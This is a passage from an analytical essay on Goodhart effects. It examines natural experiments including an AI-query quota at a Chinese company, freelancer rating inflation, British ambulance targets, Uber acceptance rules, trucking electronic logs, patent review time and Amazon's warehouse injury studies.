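If customers confirm 98% of deliveries in ordinary weeks, and couriers really made the extra deliveries in the hypothetical table, the rate should also be about 98% in weeks that end just past 100 deliveries. If couriers made up all the extra deliveries, the rate should fall to about 95%, because false deliveries would be about 3% of the total in those weeks. A platform with thousands of weeks of data could detect this small difference. If the rate stays near 98% but the same couriers have unusually low totals the following week, they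 were probably shifting deliveries between weeks. Where no second record exists, a change in the stakes can help identify the cause, as it can for the bunching that researchers have found at an AI-use quota and in ambulance response times.

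## Natural experiments in which the stakes of a metric changed

In March 2025 a large Chinese medical-device company gave its sales, research and office staff an AI assistant, and fewer than one in six of them tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to use it a minimum amount. Three months later it halved that minimum, but many branches kept enforcing the old one. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares employees at the same company who faced different targets in the same month. The researchers could also read every query, so they could see how people reached the target instead of inferring it from a spike in usage at that level.

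### A quota for AI queries

Employees could use the assistant to search and summarise the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. It let a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60 by hand. The company wanted more work of this kind, but that is hard to measure, so it counted queries. On March 31 the chief executive's office told about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries each per month. Anyone who fell short once would get a formal warning, and anyone who fell short repeatedly would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

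The mandate got people to try the tool. The share of employees who had ever submitted a query was 14.8% at the end of March, 46% at the end of April and 59.1% at the end of June. These figures include people who tried the tool only once, so they don't show how many came to rely on it. The mandate began in every branch on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and some of these people would presumably have tried a new tool eventually. But use had been low all month and jumped as soon as the order came out, so the order is by far the most likely cause.

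Query counts clustered at the quota. Of the months in which an employee used the assistant, 12% ended with exactly 200 queries and 95% with no more than 220. Many employees put off their queries until late in the month. Each workday early in the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few accounted for 7% or 8%.

Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries either repeated word for word a query the same employee had already made that month or had nothing to do with work. An AI model judged whether queries were relevant to work, and its labels agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The 31% probably understates the padding, because a sensible question about a product counted as work even if the employee had no use for the answer. The repeats clustered near the monthly deadline, which suggests padding, though some people may have repeated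 a question hoping for a better reply.

Branches reported that employees found the quota time-consuming and hard to meet. In July headquarters lowered it to 100, without looking at the queries, and announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as an order, while others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. The assistant showed employees their running total but not the target, so employees in branches that had not yet switched had no easy way to learn that it had changed, and their totals kept clustering near 200.

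The researchers compared the change in branches that switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if queries per employee had fallen by 40 in the first group and by 11 in the second, they would attribute a fall of 29 to the lower target. Their estimates are per employee per month:

| Outcome | Effect of halving the target | 95% confidence interval |
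|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Measured use fell by 30% of its average, and about nine-tenths of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. But the response differed between employees. Those who had been finishing close to 200 cut about 59 queries a month, of which 20 were work-related. The rest kept their totals steady but replaced about 13 low-quality queries with 14 work-related ones. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated average loss of work-related queries rose from 2.7 to 8.7. The evidence is therefore good that most of the lost queries were worthless, but weaker that the company lost no useful ones.

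Sales are the only measure of the goal that does not depend on the queries themselves, and the researchers had sales data for just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. The estimated 7% increase in sales barely changes when any one branch is left out. But 7% is a lot for such a small change in the working month. Salespeople submitted about 28 fewer low-quality queries, which at two minutes each would save them less than an hour. Gong and colleagues also estimated how a salesperson's sales varied with each type of query from month to month. Based on those estimates, the drop in queries should have come with an increase in sales of about 0.7%, a tenth of what they found.

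The rush to fill the quota may have done extra damage if it came just as salespeople were trying to close deals. Branches may also have chosen when to switch, and a branch that acts on a memo at once may be better run in other ways. Sales trends were similar in both groups of branches before the change, and the branches that switched resembled the others in size, staff and earlier AI use. These checks make a hidden difference less likely but can't exclude one that appeared at the same time as the switch. The direction of the sales result is more believable than its size.

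This case comes close to passing the test for a Goodhart effect. When the company lowered the quota, the metric fell by almost a third and performance on the goal improved, as far as anyone measured it. The second hundred queries were on the whole useless and perhaps harmful. No branch tried a quota of zero, so it is unknown whether that would have been better still. Workers also gamed the lower quota. In 11% of active months the total was exactly 100, and 18% of queries were still repeated or off-task.

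### When the raters' standards move

The employees who padded their query counts spoiled that metric themselves, but customer ratings can lose their meaning even if the workers do nothing. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied a large online market where clients hire freelancers for jobs such as programming, design and data entry. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years by the paper's count, although its data run from 2007 to 2016. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 over the longer period.

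Ratings may have risen because freelancers improved or because the platform got better at matching them with clients. To find out, the researchers used the comments that clients wrote alongside their stars as a second measure of satisfaction. They trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from comments, using only reviews from the earliest quarter, and then applied it to later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 in that first quarter to 4.86 by early 2016, but the comments from early 2016 would have earned only 4.25 by the old standard. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from clients giving more stars for the same level of satisfaction. With a model trained on later reviews, the estimate was 57%.

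The same written feedback also came with more stars than before. In a later draft, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) report that clients who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. If clients' language had also become more generous, actual rating inflation would be higher than these estimates.

The platform then changed the stakes. In April 2013 it had started asking clients whether they would hire the freelancer again, with the answer hidden from both the freelancer and future clients. Of the clients who answered "definitely not", 28.4% still gave four or more stars in public, whereas clients who gave positive private answers almost never left a bad public rating. From June 2014 the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months the private scores gradually fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly.

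In March 2015 the platform began to publish the private scores on freelancers' profiles. It showed only an average, updated after every five new scores, so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. A low private score could now, for the first time, lose a freelancer work. The scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by about 0.13 points on average.

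That is a small change on a ten-point scale, but the gap was still widening by about 0.011 points a month. Filippas and colleagues calculate that at this pace the average would reach the maximum in about seven years. The projection is fragile because it extends little more than a year of data in a straight line, and the public ratings had risen quickly at first and then levelled off.

Every client experienced the change at the same time, so there was no control group. The researchers instead compared two measures of the same jobs. This comparison would be misleading if publishing the scores had also changed how people wrote comments, but there is no obvious reason why it should have, because the comments were already public. The gap also widened when the researchers compared clients with their own earlier ratings, so the arrival of more generous clients does not fully explain it.

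Clients had little reason to fear revenge, because freelancers could not identify them. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many clients did not want to hurt a freelancer's prospects. In their model, a client who has received bad work weighs the satisfaction of being honest against a share of the harm a bad rating does to the freelancer.

Suppose half of all freelancers do good work 90% of the time and the other half do so 50% of the time. A good job is worth $100 and a bad one nothing, and clients pay what they expect the work to be worth. If everyone rates honestly, a freelancer whose last rating was good can charge about $76 and one whose last rating was bad about $57, so a bad rating costs the freelancer $19. If a client minds that loss a tenth as much as she would mind losing the money herself, giving a bad rating feels to her like losing $1.90. If she values honesty at only $1, she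 will rate bad work as good.

Once every client does the same, a good rating carries no information, and freelancers who have one can charge $70, the value of an average freelancer. A bad rating would still cost them about $13. The client's share of that is $1.30, which is still more than $1, so no client has a reason to become honest again.

With five stars instead of two grades, rating inflation can reinforce itself. As fives become normal, a four does as much damage as a three once did, so considerate clients stop giving fours too. The published paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), reports rising ratings in all five online marketplaces it examined, but it separates inflation from improvement in only one.

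Fear of retaliation does affect ratings in some settings. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* describes an experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews until both host and guest had submitted theirs, which reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. But hiding reviews doesn't stop people from inflating ratings out of kindness, which they are more likely to do when a low rating can cause more harm. If a ride-hailing company threatens to drop drivers who average below 4.6, passengers who know about the threat have a reason to give five stars for a mediocre trip. The ratings then become less informative because more depends on them, even if no driver has asked for five stars. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the customer would be the party with its own goals.

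### Eight minutes to an emergency call

Around 2000, governments in Britain set ambulance services the same target but attached very different stakes to it. The target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the results in England with those in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

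From 2002 to 2005 the English authorities gave each ambulance trust, the public body that runs a local service, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of its category A calls in time would get zero stars. Newspapers printed the results, and the chief executives of failing trusts risked losing their jobs. Wales had to meet the same target as England by the end of 2001. When the Welsh service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% and then to 60%, and did not publicly shame the service. Scotland and Northern Ireland set later deadlines, so Wales is the closest comparison.

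The number of English trusts that met the target rose from three to 26, out of just over 30. Across the other three countries, services reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time, and in Northern Ireland the figure for 2005–06 was 51%. Different definitions do not explain the gap between England and Wales. Auditors examined 471,000 Welsh calls and found that the English rules would have put only 0.6% more in category A.

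The four countries differed in many other ways, and only one of them had star ratings, so comparing them provides only weak evidence on its own. Welsh auditors found old ambulances, rigid shifts and failed purchases of equipment, any of which could have kept the service slow under any system of ratings. But the Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services, and Bevan and Hamblin cite research showing that overall funding did not explain the differences in performance between the four health services.

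More persuasive evidence comes from within England, where the same trusts faced several standards with different stakes. The table shows how many trusts met each standard.

| Standard | Role in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
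| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor, then changed in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trusts improved most where failure would have had the worst consequences for them. If better funding or new vehicles had produced the whole improvement, less urgent patients should have benefited too. But the trusts' record on the minor standard got worse, as the multitask problem predicts, although the definition of that standard changed during the final year. Trusts may have sent ambulances to urgent calls at the expense of the others. Or control rooms may have moved calls that were easy to reach into category A, which would leave the slower ones outside it.

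Trusts also tampered with the data. Inspectors discovered that staff at one service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. The inspectors then checked every English trust, using a method similar to bunching. They fitted a trend to the number of calls answered in the minute before the deadline, used it to predict the number in the minute after, and looked for a shortfall. They found signs of such corrections in about a third of trusts. At another trust, times spiked at every whole minute because staff had innocently rounded the times they entered by hand.

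The inspectors estimated that corrections had improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, whereas some trusts had improved by up to 20%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the ratings produced substantial real improvements. London's service rose from 40% to 75.1% after it reformed its planning and management, and Essex improved its staffing and bought new vehicles.

The 6% covers only altered times. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock, and the share of calls they put in category A varied fivefold. Suppose a trust has 1,000 category A calls and reaches 700 of them in time, or 70%. If it later moves 70 of the late calls to a lower category, it has reached 700 out of 930, or 75.3%. It then meets the target without falsifying any times or reaching anybody sooner. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms did things like this, but the inspectors found hard evidence only once.

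The tampering continued after it was exposed. After whistleblowers came forward, a 2006 audit found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. In Wiltshire, control-room staff altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, even though inspectors had identified the trust as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier. The star ratings had ended by then, but the target remained, and the auditors blamed a culture in which managers' jobs depended on hitting targets.

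The government wanted fewer deaths, and had said that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 who had heart attacks. Bevan and Hamblin do not have survival figures to check this. A Scottish study of patients whose hearts had stopped estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would raise the share who survived to leave hospital from 6% to between 8% and 10%. So real reductions in response times probably did save lives, but nobody can tell from the response times how many. Some trusts reportedly kept their ambulances in towns, where they could reach more calls in eight minutes, and this would have left rural patients waiting longer. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also recording how often crews restart a patient's heart, which is harder to improve by moving a call to another category.

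### Letting drivers refuse trips

Most Uber drivers used to accept trips without knowing the destination or fare. In California, drivers who refused too many could also lose status in Uber Pro, the company's rewards scheme. In December 2019, Uber announced in *Keeping you in the driver's seat* that California drivers would now see the destination, distance and estimated fare before accepting a trip, and that their acceptance rate would no longer affect their status. Every driver in the state would have these features by mid-January 2020.

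Uber made the changes after California passed AB 5, a law that made it harder to treat drivers as independent contractors. Its announcement attributed them to drivers' requests and new state laws. Axios' *Uber rolls out changes to California ride-hailing in wake of new law* (2020) describes them as steps to give drivers more autonomy, both in appearance and in practice. A Los Angeles driver named Oscar told Marketplace (2019) that seeing destinations would let him pick trips that ended near his home or his appointments.

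Many drivers used the freedom to decline requests. By April 2021, a third of California drivers were declining more than 80% of their requests, according to Uber figures that the technology news site Verdict cited from the San Francisco Chronicle. About a fifth of would-be passengers could not find a ride, seven times the earlier share. The weekly completion rate for trips to and from the San Francisco and Los Angeles airports had fallen by 60%. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) adds that pickup times in the state had risen by 56%.

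These figures do not isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because drivers gained information at the same time. Suppose four in ten offers are bad, but a driver cannot tell which. She gains nothing by refusing four at random, with or without a penalty. Once she can see the destinations, she can refuse the four bad ones. During 2020 Uber also let drivers multiply their own fares and stopped giving passengers a fixed price in advance. The company reported a 117% rise in cancellations by riders, which it blamed on the pricing rather than on drivers declining trips.

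The pandemic also makes the results harder to interpret. It disrupted demand for rides, especially to airports, and by 2021 drivers were scarce. Uber could have compared California with states where it had kept the old rules, but its post gives figures only for California. Uber also had an interest in making the experiment look like a failure. The reported changes are large enough to suggest that drivers' refusals made the service less reliable, but they don't establish by how much.

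In April 2021 Uber took away drivers' power to set fares. On May 18 it announced that they would see trip details in advance only if they had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. Business Insider's *Uber gave drivers more control to prove they're independent* (2021) points to another reason for the reversal. California voters had since approved Proposition 22, which exempted Uber from AB 5, so the company no longer needed to show that its drivers were independent. The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices amid Driver Shortage* (2021) notes that Uber had first shown drivers this information as part of its campaign for the proposition. The two explanations are compatible, since drivers' refusals gave Uber a reason to change the rules and the vote made it safe to do so.

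Under the new rule, drivers who refused too many trips lost information instead of rewards. A driver who wanted only three out of ten trips had to accept two unwanted ones or choose without that information. Cancelling counted as declining, so she could not protect her rate by accepting a trip and dropping it a few minutes later. Uber recommended that drivers protect their rate by going offline when they were not ready for requests. Uber reported that the five-in-ten rule had improved pickup times in tests, but did not say by how much.

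Uber later tried changing the pay instead of the penalty. In 2022 it introduced a new pay formula in many American cities and began showing drivers fares and destinations before they accepted trips. A spokesperson said in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that drivers would earn less on longer trips but should earn more on shorter ones. If drivers had been refusing short trips because they paid badly, higher pay would make them more willing to accept those trips without any target. Some drivers told The Markup that they were mostly earning less overall.

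A driver's acceptance rate mainly shows obedience when drivers cannot see trips before accepting them and are penalized for refusing, but when they can see the trips and refuse freely, it shows how many offers are worth taking at the price. Removing the stakes therefore probably made the metric more informative, while passengers found it harder to get a ride.

### Raising, lowering and removing stakes

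Wherever an organisation raised the stakes, the metric rose. Progress toward the goal depended on what people had to do to raise it. To meet the eight-minute target, a trust usually had to get an ambulance to the call in time, and altering the records carried some risk, whereas an employee could produce a pointless AI query in seconds. This is the difference between a high and a low *k* in the model of the claims clerk. The ratings do not fit that model, because a client could raise a freelancer's score without the freelancer making any effort, real or fake.

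The same question helps explain why lowering the stakes did the Chinese company so little harm and may have done Uber a great deal. A query that an employee submits only to fill a quota is waste, but a trip that a driver accepts only to protect her rate still gets a passenger to the airport. Uber's old rule burdened drivers, but when it was removed and they stopped accepting such trips, some passengers were left without a ride.

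Lowering a target is also different from lowering the stakes. The Chinese company halved its quota but kept the fine, and behaviour changed at once. The Welsh government cut its ambulance target twice, but there had been little penalty for missing it, and the service missed the lower targets too. In 2004 England removed a standard for less urgent calls from the star ratings for six months, and performance on it worsened during that time, so at least some real work had depended on the standard.

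Some benefits of a target may outlast it. People who have tried an AI assistant because of a quota will still know what it can do if the quota ends, whereas an ambulance service has to be fast every day. A strict temporary target may therefore make more sense for getting people to try something than for keeping them doing it. Gong and colleagues' results fit this idea but do not test it, since no branch dropped its quota entirely.

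Organisations tend to change the stakes when they are unhappy with the results. Employees had complained about the query quota, and Uber thought drivers were refusing too many trips. Metrics that work reasonably well are less likely to produce a natural experiment, so these cases probably give too bleak a picture of metrics in general. The cases also lack records of what happened to the workers' health. Researchers have studied workers' health after other changes, including Amazon's pause in disciplining warehouse workers for slowness and an American rule requiring truckers to log their hours electronically.

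## Safety and quality losses under metered targets

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, lists research problems for people who build machine-learning systems. One is how to avoid *negative side effects*, the damage that pursuing an objective does to things the objective leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. The objective covers only the box, so it gives the robot no reason to go around the vase. The paper treats reward hacking as a separate problem, since the robot that knocks over the vase really has moved the box.

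A picker who leaves heavy items to a colleague is gaming her rate. If she instead picks faster and injures her back, the retailer gets its orders out sooner, so her rate is still a good proxy for output, but the target has done harm. This is also a Goodhart effect if the retailer wants healthy staff as well as shipped orders, because past some speed a higher rate no longer serves that goal as well as before. Otherwise the injury is only a side effect. To measure this kind of harm, researchers need records of what the metric leaves out, and in trucking they have unusually good ones.

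### Electronic logs in American trucks

American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and must then take 10 hours off. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 18, 2017, nearly all had to use electronic logging devices. According to a summary by the University of Arkansas's Walton College, the government had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by keeping tired drivers off the road.

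*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested that expectation with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. The control group was eight of the largest carriers, which had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

Drivers did obey the hours rules more often after the mandate, with hours violations falling 43% among single-truck carriers. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an article by the researchers for the trade site MHL News, gives the figures by stage. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% during a few months of light enforcement and to 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. The regulator's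 data, reported in Overdrive's *Hours of service citations cut in half under ELD mandate, FMCSA says*, show a similar drop of about half across the industry.

But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes, increased. Single-truck carriers had 26% more of them after the mandate. The raw counts for owner-operators rose even more, from 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 in the same months of 2018, while those for large carriers rose by 6.5%.

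Scott and colleagues explain this with an idea from criminology, *offense displacement*, in which people who face closer monitoring of one offence commit more of another. This is the multitask problem with a penalty instead of a bonus. Most of these drivers earn more the farther they drive. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles by driving for 12 hours at an average of 55 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours. With an accurate log, he has to average 60 miles an hour to cover the same distance in 11 hours, or lose a twelfth of his pay.

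Delays make the pressure worse, because the 14-hour window keeps running while a truck stands still. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes a married couple, Lisa and Lee Schmitt, who came on duty at 9 a.m. to collect a load of eggs. A repair and slow loading delayed them until 2 p.m., and they had to stop driving by 11 that night. Before the mandate they might have entered false hours, but now a delayed driver can make up lost time only by hurrying on the road. FreightWaves also cites a 2018 federal study in which 15 more minutes of waiting raised the expected crash rate by 6.2%. That fits with drivers hurrying to catch up, though long waits may also tire them.

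Even a modest shift towards unsafe driving could cancel the benefit of the mandate. According to the Walton College summary, earlier research had found only a limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, but a much stronger one for unsafe driving. Small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers'. Owner-operators had 11.6% more crashes per week than in the same months of the previous year, while large carriers had slightly fewer.

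In University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop says that the additional unsafe driving probably caused more crashes. The journal article says only that crashes may have increased, and that caution seems right. Overdrive's *Study*, which covers an early version of the research, objects that the researchers did not know how many miles the trucks drove or who was at fault in the crashes. The researchers did adjust for national freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but neither adjustment shows how far small carriers drove. If owner-operators drove 10% more miles in 2018, their crashes per mile rose by only about 1.5%. They would have had to drive well over 11.6% more for their crash rate to have fallen noticeably, so the evidence is stronger that the mandate failed to make them safer than that it made them more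 dangerous. But the data end five months after strict enforcement began, and drivers and their customers may have adjusted later.

Other data contradict the finding on speeding. Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, told the trucking magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically. He credited telematics systems, which report a truck's speed to the office and are often installed along with logging devices. This monitoring could matter a great deal in a big fleet but hardly at all for an owner-operator, who has no manager watching. Bryan also compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, so his "before" period includes a winter and more than three months when the mandate already applied.

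These differences do not remove the conflict entirely. In the early version of the study, unsafe-driving violations rose at carriers of every size, including by 12% at those with more than 1,000 trucks. FreightWaves, citing regulators' figures, reports that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023, but those figures start after the mandate, so they can't be used to determine its effect.

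If Bryan is right about telematics, a carrier can stop displacement by monitoring speed as well as hours. Drivers may then find something else to skimp on, or stop paying attention. For *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (2026), Hazarika, Marc Scott and colleagues interviewed 25 managers and some drivers. They conclude that the technology helps when managers use it for coaching, but that drivers avoid systems they find intrusive and grow numb to constant alerts.

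Some carriers still falsify their hours. In May 2026 inspectors across the country looked specifically for tampering with electronic logging devices. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the carriers they caught had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than the others. The inspectors' association, which ran the analysis, warns that this is only a correlation. Companies that tamper with their logs may well neglect their brakes too. In November the regulator removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*).

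The regulator has also begun to study the time pressure itself. FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) mentions two pilot programmes that test whether giving drivers more control over their schedules makes them safer. If drivers speed because of time pressure, unsafe driving should decline among the participants.

### Less time for each patent

Volume targets can reduce quality in much the same way. The US patent office gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and judges them partly on how many applications they complete. Examiners get less time as they are promoted, and those in a senior grade have roughly half as long as a junior colleague for the same kind of application.

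Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). They followed individual examiners from grade to grade, so differences between strict and lenient examiners do not explain the results. After a promotion that cut their time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Rejecting an application takes longer than granting it, because the examiner has to find an earlier invention and explain why it rules out the new one. A promotion also brings more authority, which may explain part of the change, but authority alone would not obviously make an examiner search less.

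A patent office that counted only completed applications would not notice that it had granted patents it should have refused. Businesses bear the cost of avoiding or challenging those patents, just as other people on the road bear part of the risk from a speeding truck.

### Amazon's Project Soteria

In warehouses, the harm usually falls on the worker. Injury rates at Amazon's warehouses fell about 40% below their 2019 level in the early months of the pandemic, and the company set up an internal study, Project Soteria, to find out why. Most of what outsiders know about the study comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon. Amazon gave the committee 285 documents, including some of the Soteria team's reports but not the underlying data.

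The team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including customer demand, staffing, the weight workers lifted, disciplinary write-ups and earlier injuries. Injury correlated most strongly with demand at the site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted.

Amazon's software automatically wrote up the slowest workers, normally 5%, and these write-ups could eventually lead to dismissal. At some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after the first write-up for speed and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The study's researchers suspected that stress and fear of losing the job were to blame.

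Amazon had paused these write-ups in March 2020, and the team concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. It recommended continuing the pause while it investigated further, and giving workers more time off. Senior managers rejected both ideas and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries without hurting productivity or on-time delivery. When Amazon resumed the write-ups in October 2020, it limited them to the slowest 3%, as the team had suggested in August, but it later returned to 5%.

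### The pause and the pandemic

The effect of the pause is hard to isolate because Amazon changed several things in the same month. It stopped monitoring rates in early March and paused the write-ups two weeks later. From early March until May 1 it also allowed unlimited unpaid time off, so workers who were sore or exhausted could stay home without risking their jobs. Demand and staffing changed too. Some workers with minor strains may have avoided the first-aid room for fear of infection, in which case reported injuries would have fallen more than actual ones.

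The dataset's size helps less than one might expect. If the pause applied to every warehouse, the team had no unaffected group and was effectively comparing a few weeks with a few others, during a highly unusual spring for the company.

Unlimited time off ended on May 1, but the write-ups stayed paused until October. Amazon's weekly injury rate was below the industry average in only eight of the 40 weeks the team compared. If the pause alone had produced those unusually low rates, they would probably have lasted longer. This is only a hint that something more temporary also mattered, because rates could have stayed well under their 2019 level without falling below the industry average. Time off is a good candidate, since the team estimated that an additional 15 hours of flexible time reduced a full-time worker's likelihood of reporting an injury by 15%.

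After the managers' request, the same team calculated that the pick rate in warehouses with robots could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries. This would have required full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and a dramatic increase in write-ups. If write-ups really double a worker's risk of injury, as the team had found earlier, a plan to keep injuries steady should not include more of them.

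### Amazon's case against Soteria

In its published response to the committee, Amazon calls Soteria flawed and outdated and says it never used the study. The response relies mainly on a second internal team, Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and scientists. In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between the shelves that robots bring to a picker's station. Amazon asked Core AI to check the analysis behind the proposal.

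Core AI found that faster workers were injured less. People who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers tended to have less skill and more "frailty", meaning an intrinsic likelihood of injury. It advised against trying the gap between shelves, and Amazon dropped the idea. One of its economists, Austin Nichols, later testified that Soteria had not controlled for other possible causes and that he did not accept that the pause had reduced injuries.

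Core AI compared different workers, so it does not establish what happens when one worker speeds up. Suppose a skilled picker is comfortable at 250 items an hour and has a 4% chance of injury in a year, while a less skilled one is comfortable at 150 and has a 7% chance. If a higher target makes each of them work 20 items an hour faster, and this adds two percentage points to each one's risk, the faster picker is still safer than the slower one, but their risks have risen to 6% and 9%.

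Core AI acknowledged much of this. It had no data on workers' targets, and noted that workers with high targets might rush and get hurt. It also could not follow a worker from one day to the next, so it could not tell whether injured workers had been slow before they were hurt or had slowed down afterward. One employee in Pennsylvania told the committee's staff that he used to make 212 picks an hour and could manage only 55 after hurting his shoulder.

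The same problem weakens Soteria's finding about write-ups. A picker with a sore back slows down, gets a write-up for it and reports the injury a week later, which makes it look as if the write-up came first and caused the injury. Amazon could test this by comparing workers just inside the slowest 5% with those just outside, who would be almost as slow but wouldn't have had the write-ups.

Amazon argues more broadly that if speed caused injuries, they would have increased as its deliveries got faster. Instead, its American rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to storing products closer to customers and cutting out steps, rather than to pushing people harder. If that is right, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast an individual picker works, so they can't show that a faster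 pick rate is harmless.

Amazon also says that its targets reflect what the vast majority of workers at a site already achieve. The committee's report gives some support for this, because in October 2020 automatic write-ups for speed went only to people working at less than half the expected rate. The committee could not establish whether that limit still applied. Under that limit, most pickers would have been in little danger of a write-up, but those who did not know about it could still have rushed to avoid one, much as Amazon's engineers inflated their token counts despite the company's assurances.

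In a third internal analysis, from 2022, Amazon's business intelligence staff found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in one type of warehouse with robots, but a weak correlation or none in several other types of building. An Amazon witness criticised the analysis for leaving out factors such as workers' length of service. The three analyses make it plausible that pace contributes to injuries in some jobs, but none shows how much the threat of discipline adds.

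### Rulings and injury figures since 2024

Washington state regulators cited Amazon for repetitive movements and a fast pace of work at three facilities, but a judge vacated the citations in July 2024. Claims Journal (2024), relying on Amazon's account of a ruling that was not yet public, reported that the judge had found too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. Amazon won again that October, and The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* reported that the state planned to take the case to superior court. The judge had heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, so the ruling deserves some weight. But it decided whether the state had proved its case about three buildings, not whether the pace was safe.

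Other states have focused on quotas. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in June 2024 under a law meant to protect workers from dangerous quotas, according to O'Donovan and Gurley in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. Open Society Foundations, which helped fund the union's campaign, reports in *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* that New York's labor department began investigating a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers in early November 2026.

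Amazon's more recent injury figures look good or bad depending on the comparison. *Failure To Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, puts Amazon's 2024 rate of serious injuries at nearly twice that of other warehouse employers. It also finds that 38% of Amazon's American workers were in facilities where the injury rate had risen since 2023. Amazon reports that recordable injuries in its American warehouses fell by 16% in 2025 and by 39% over six years, while the rate of injuries that led to time off work did not change in 2025.

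These figures are compatible, because an employer can improve quickly and still be more dangerous than its competitors. Amazon's method of recording injuries is also disputed. Even perfect records would not isolate the effect of targets, because Amazon has spent over $2.5 billion on safety since 2019, including on robots that do some of the lifting.

### Injuries without cut corners

Around 2021 another internal study, Project Elderwand, looked at how many times a picker in a robotics warehouse could repeat a movement before the strain on the lower back became excessive. The team put the upper limit at 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers averaged 2,398 a shift, and at some facilities the figure could exceed 3,000.

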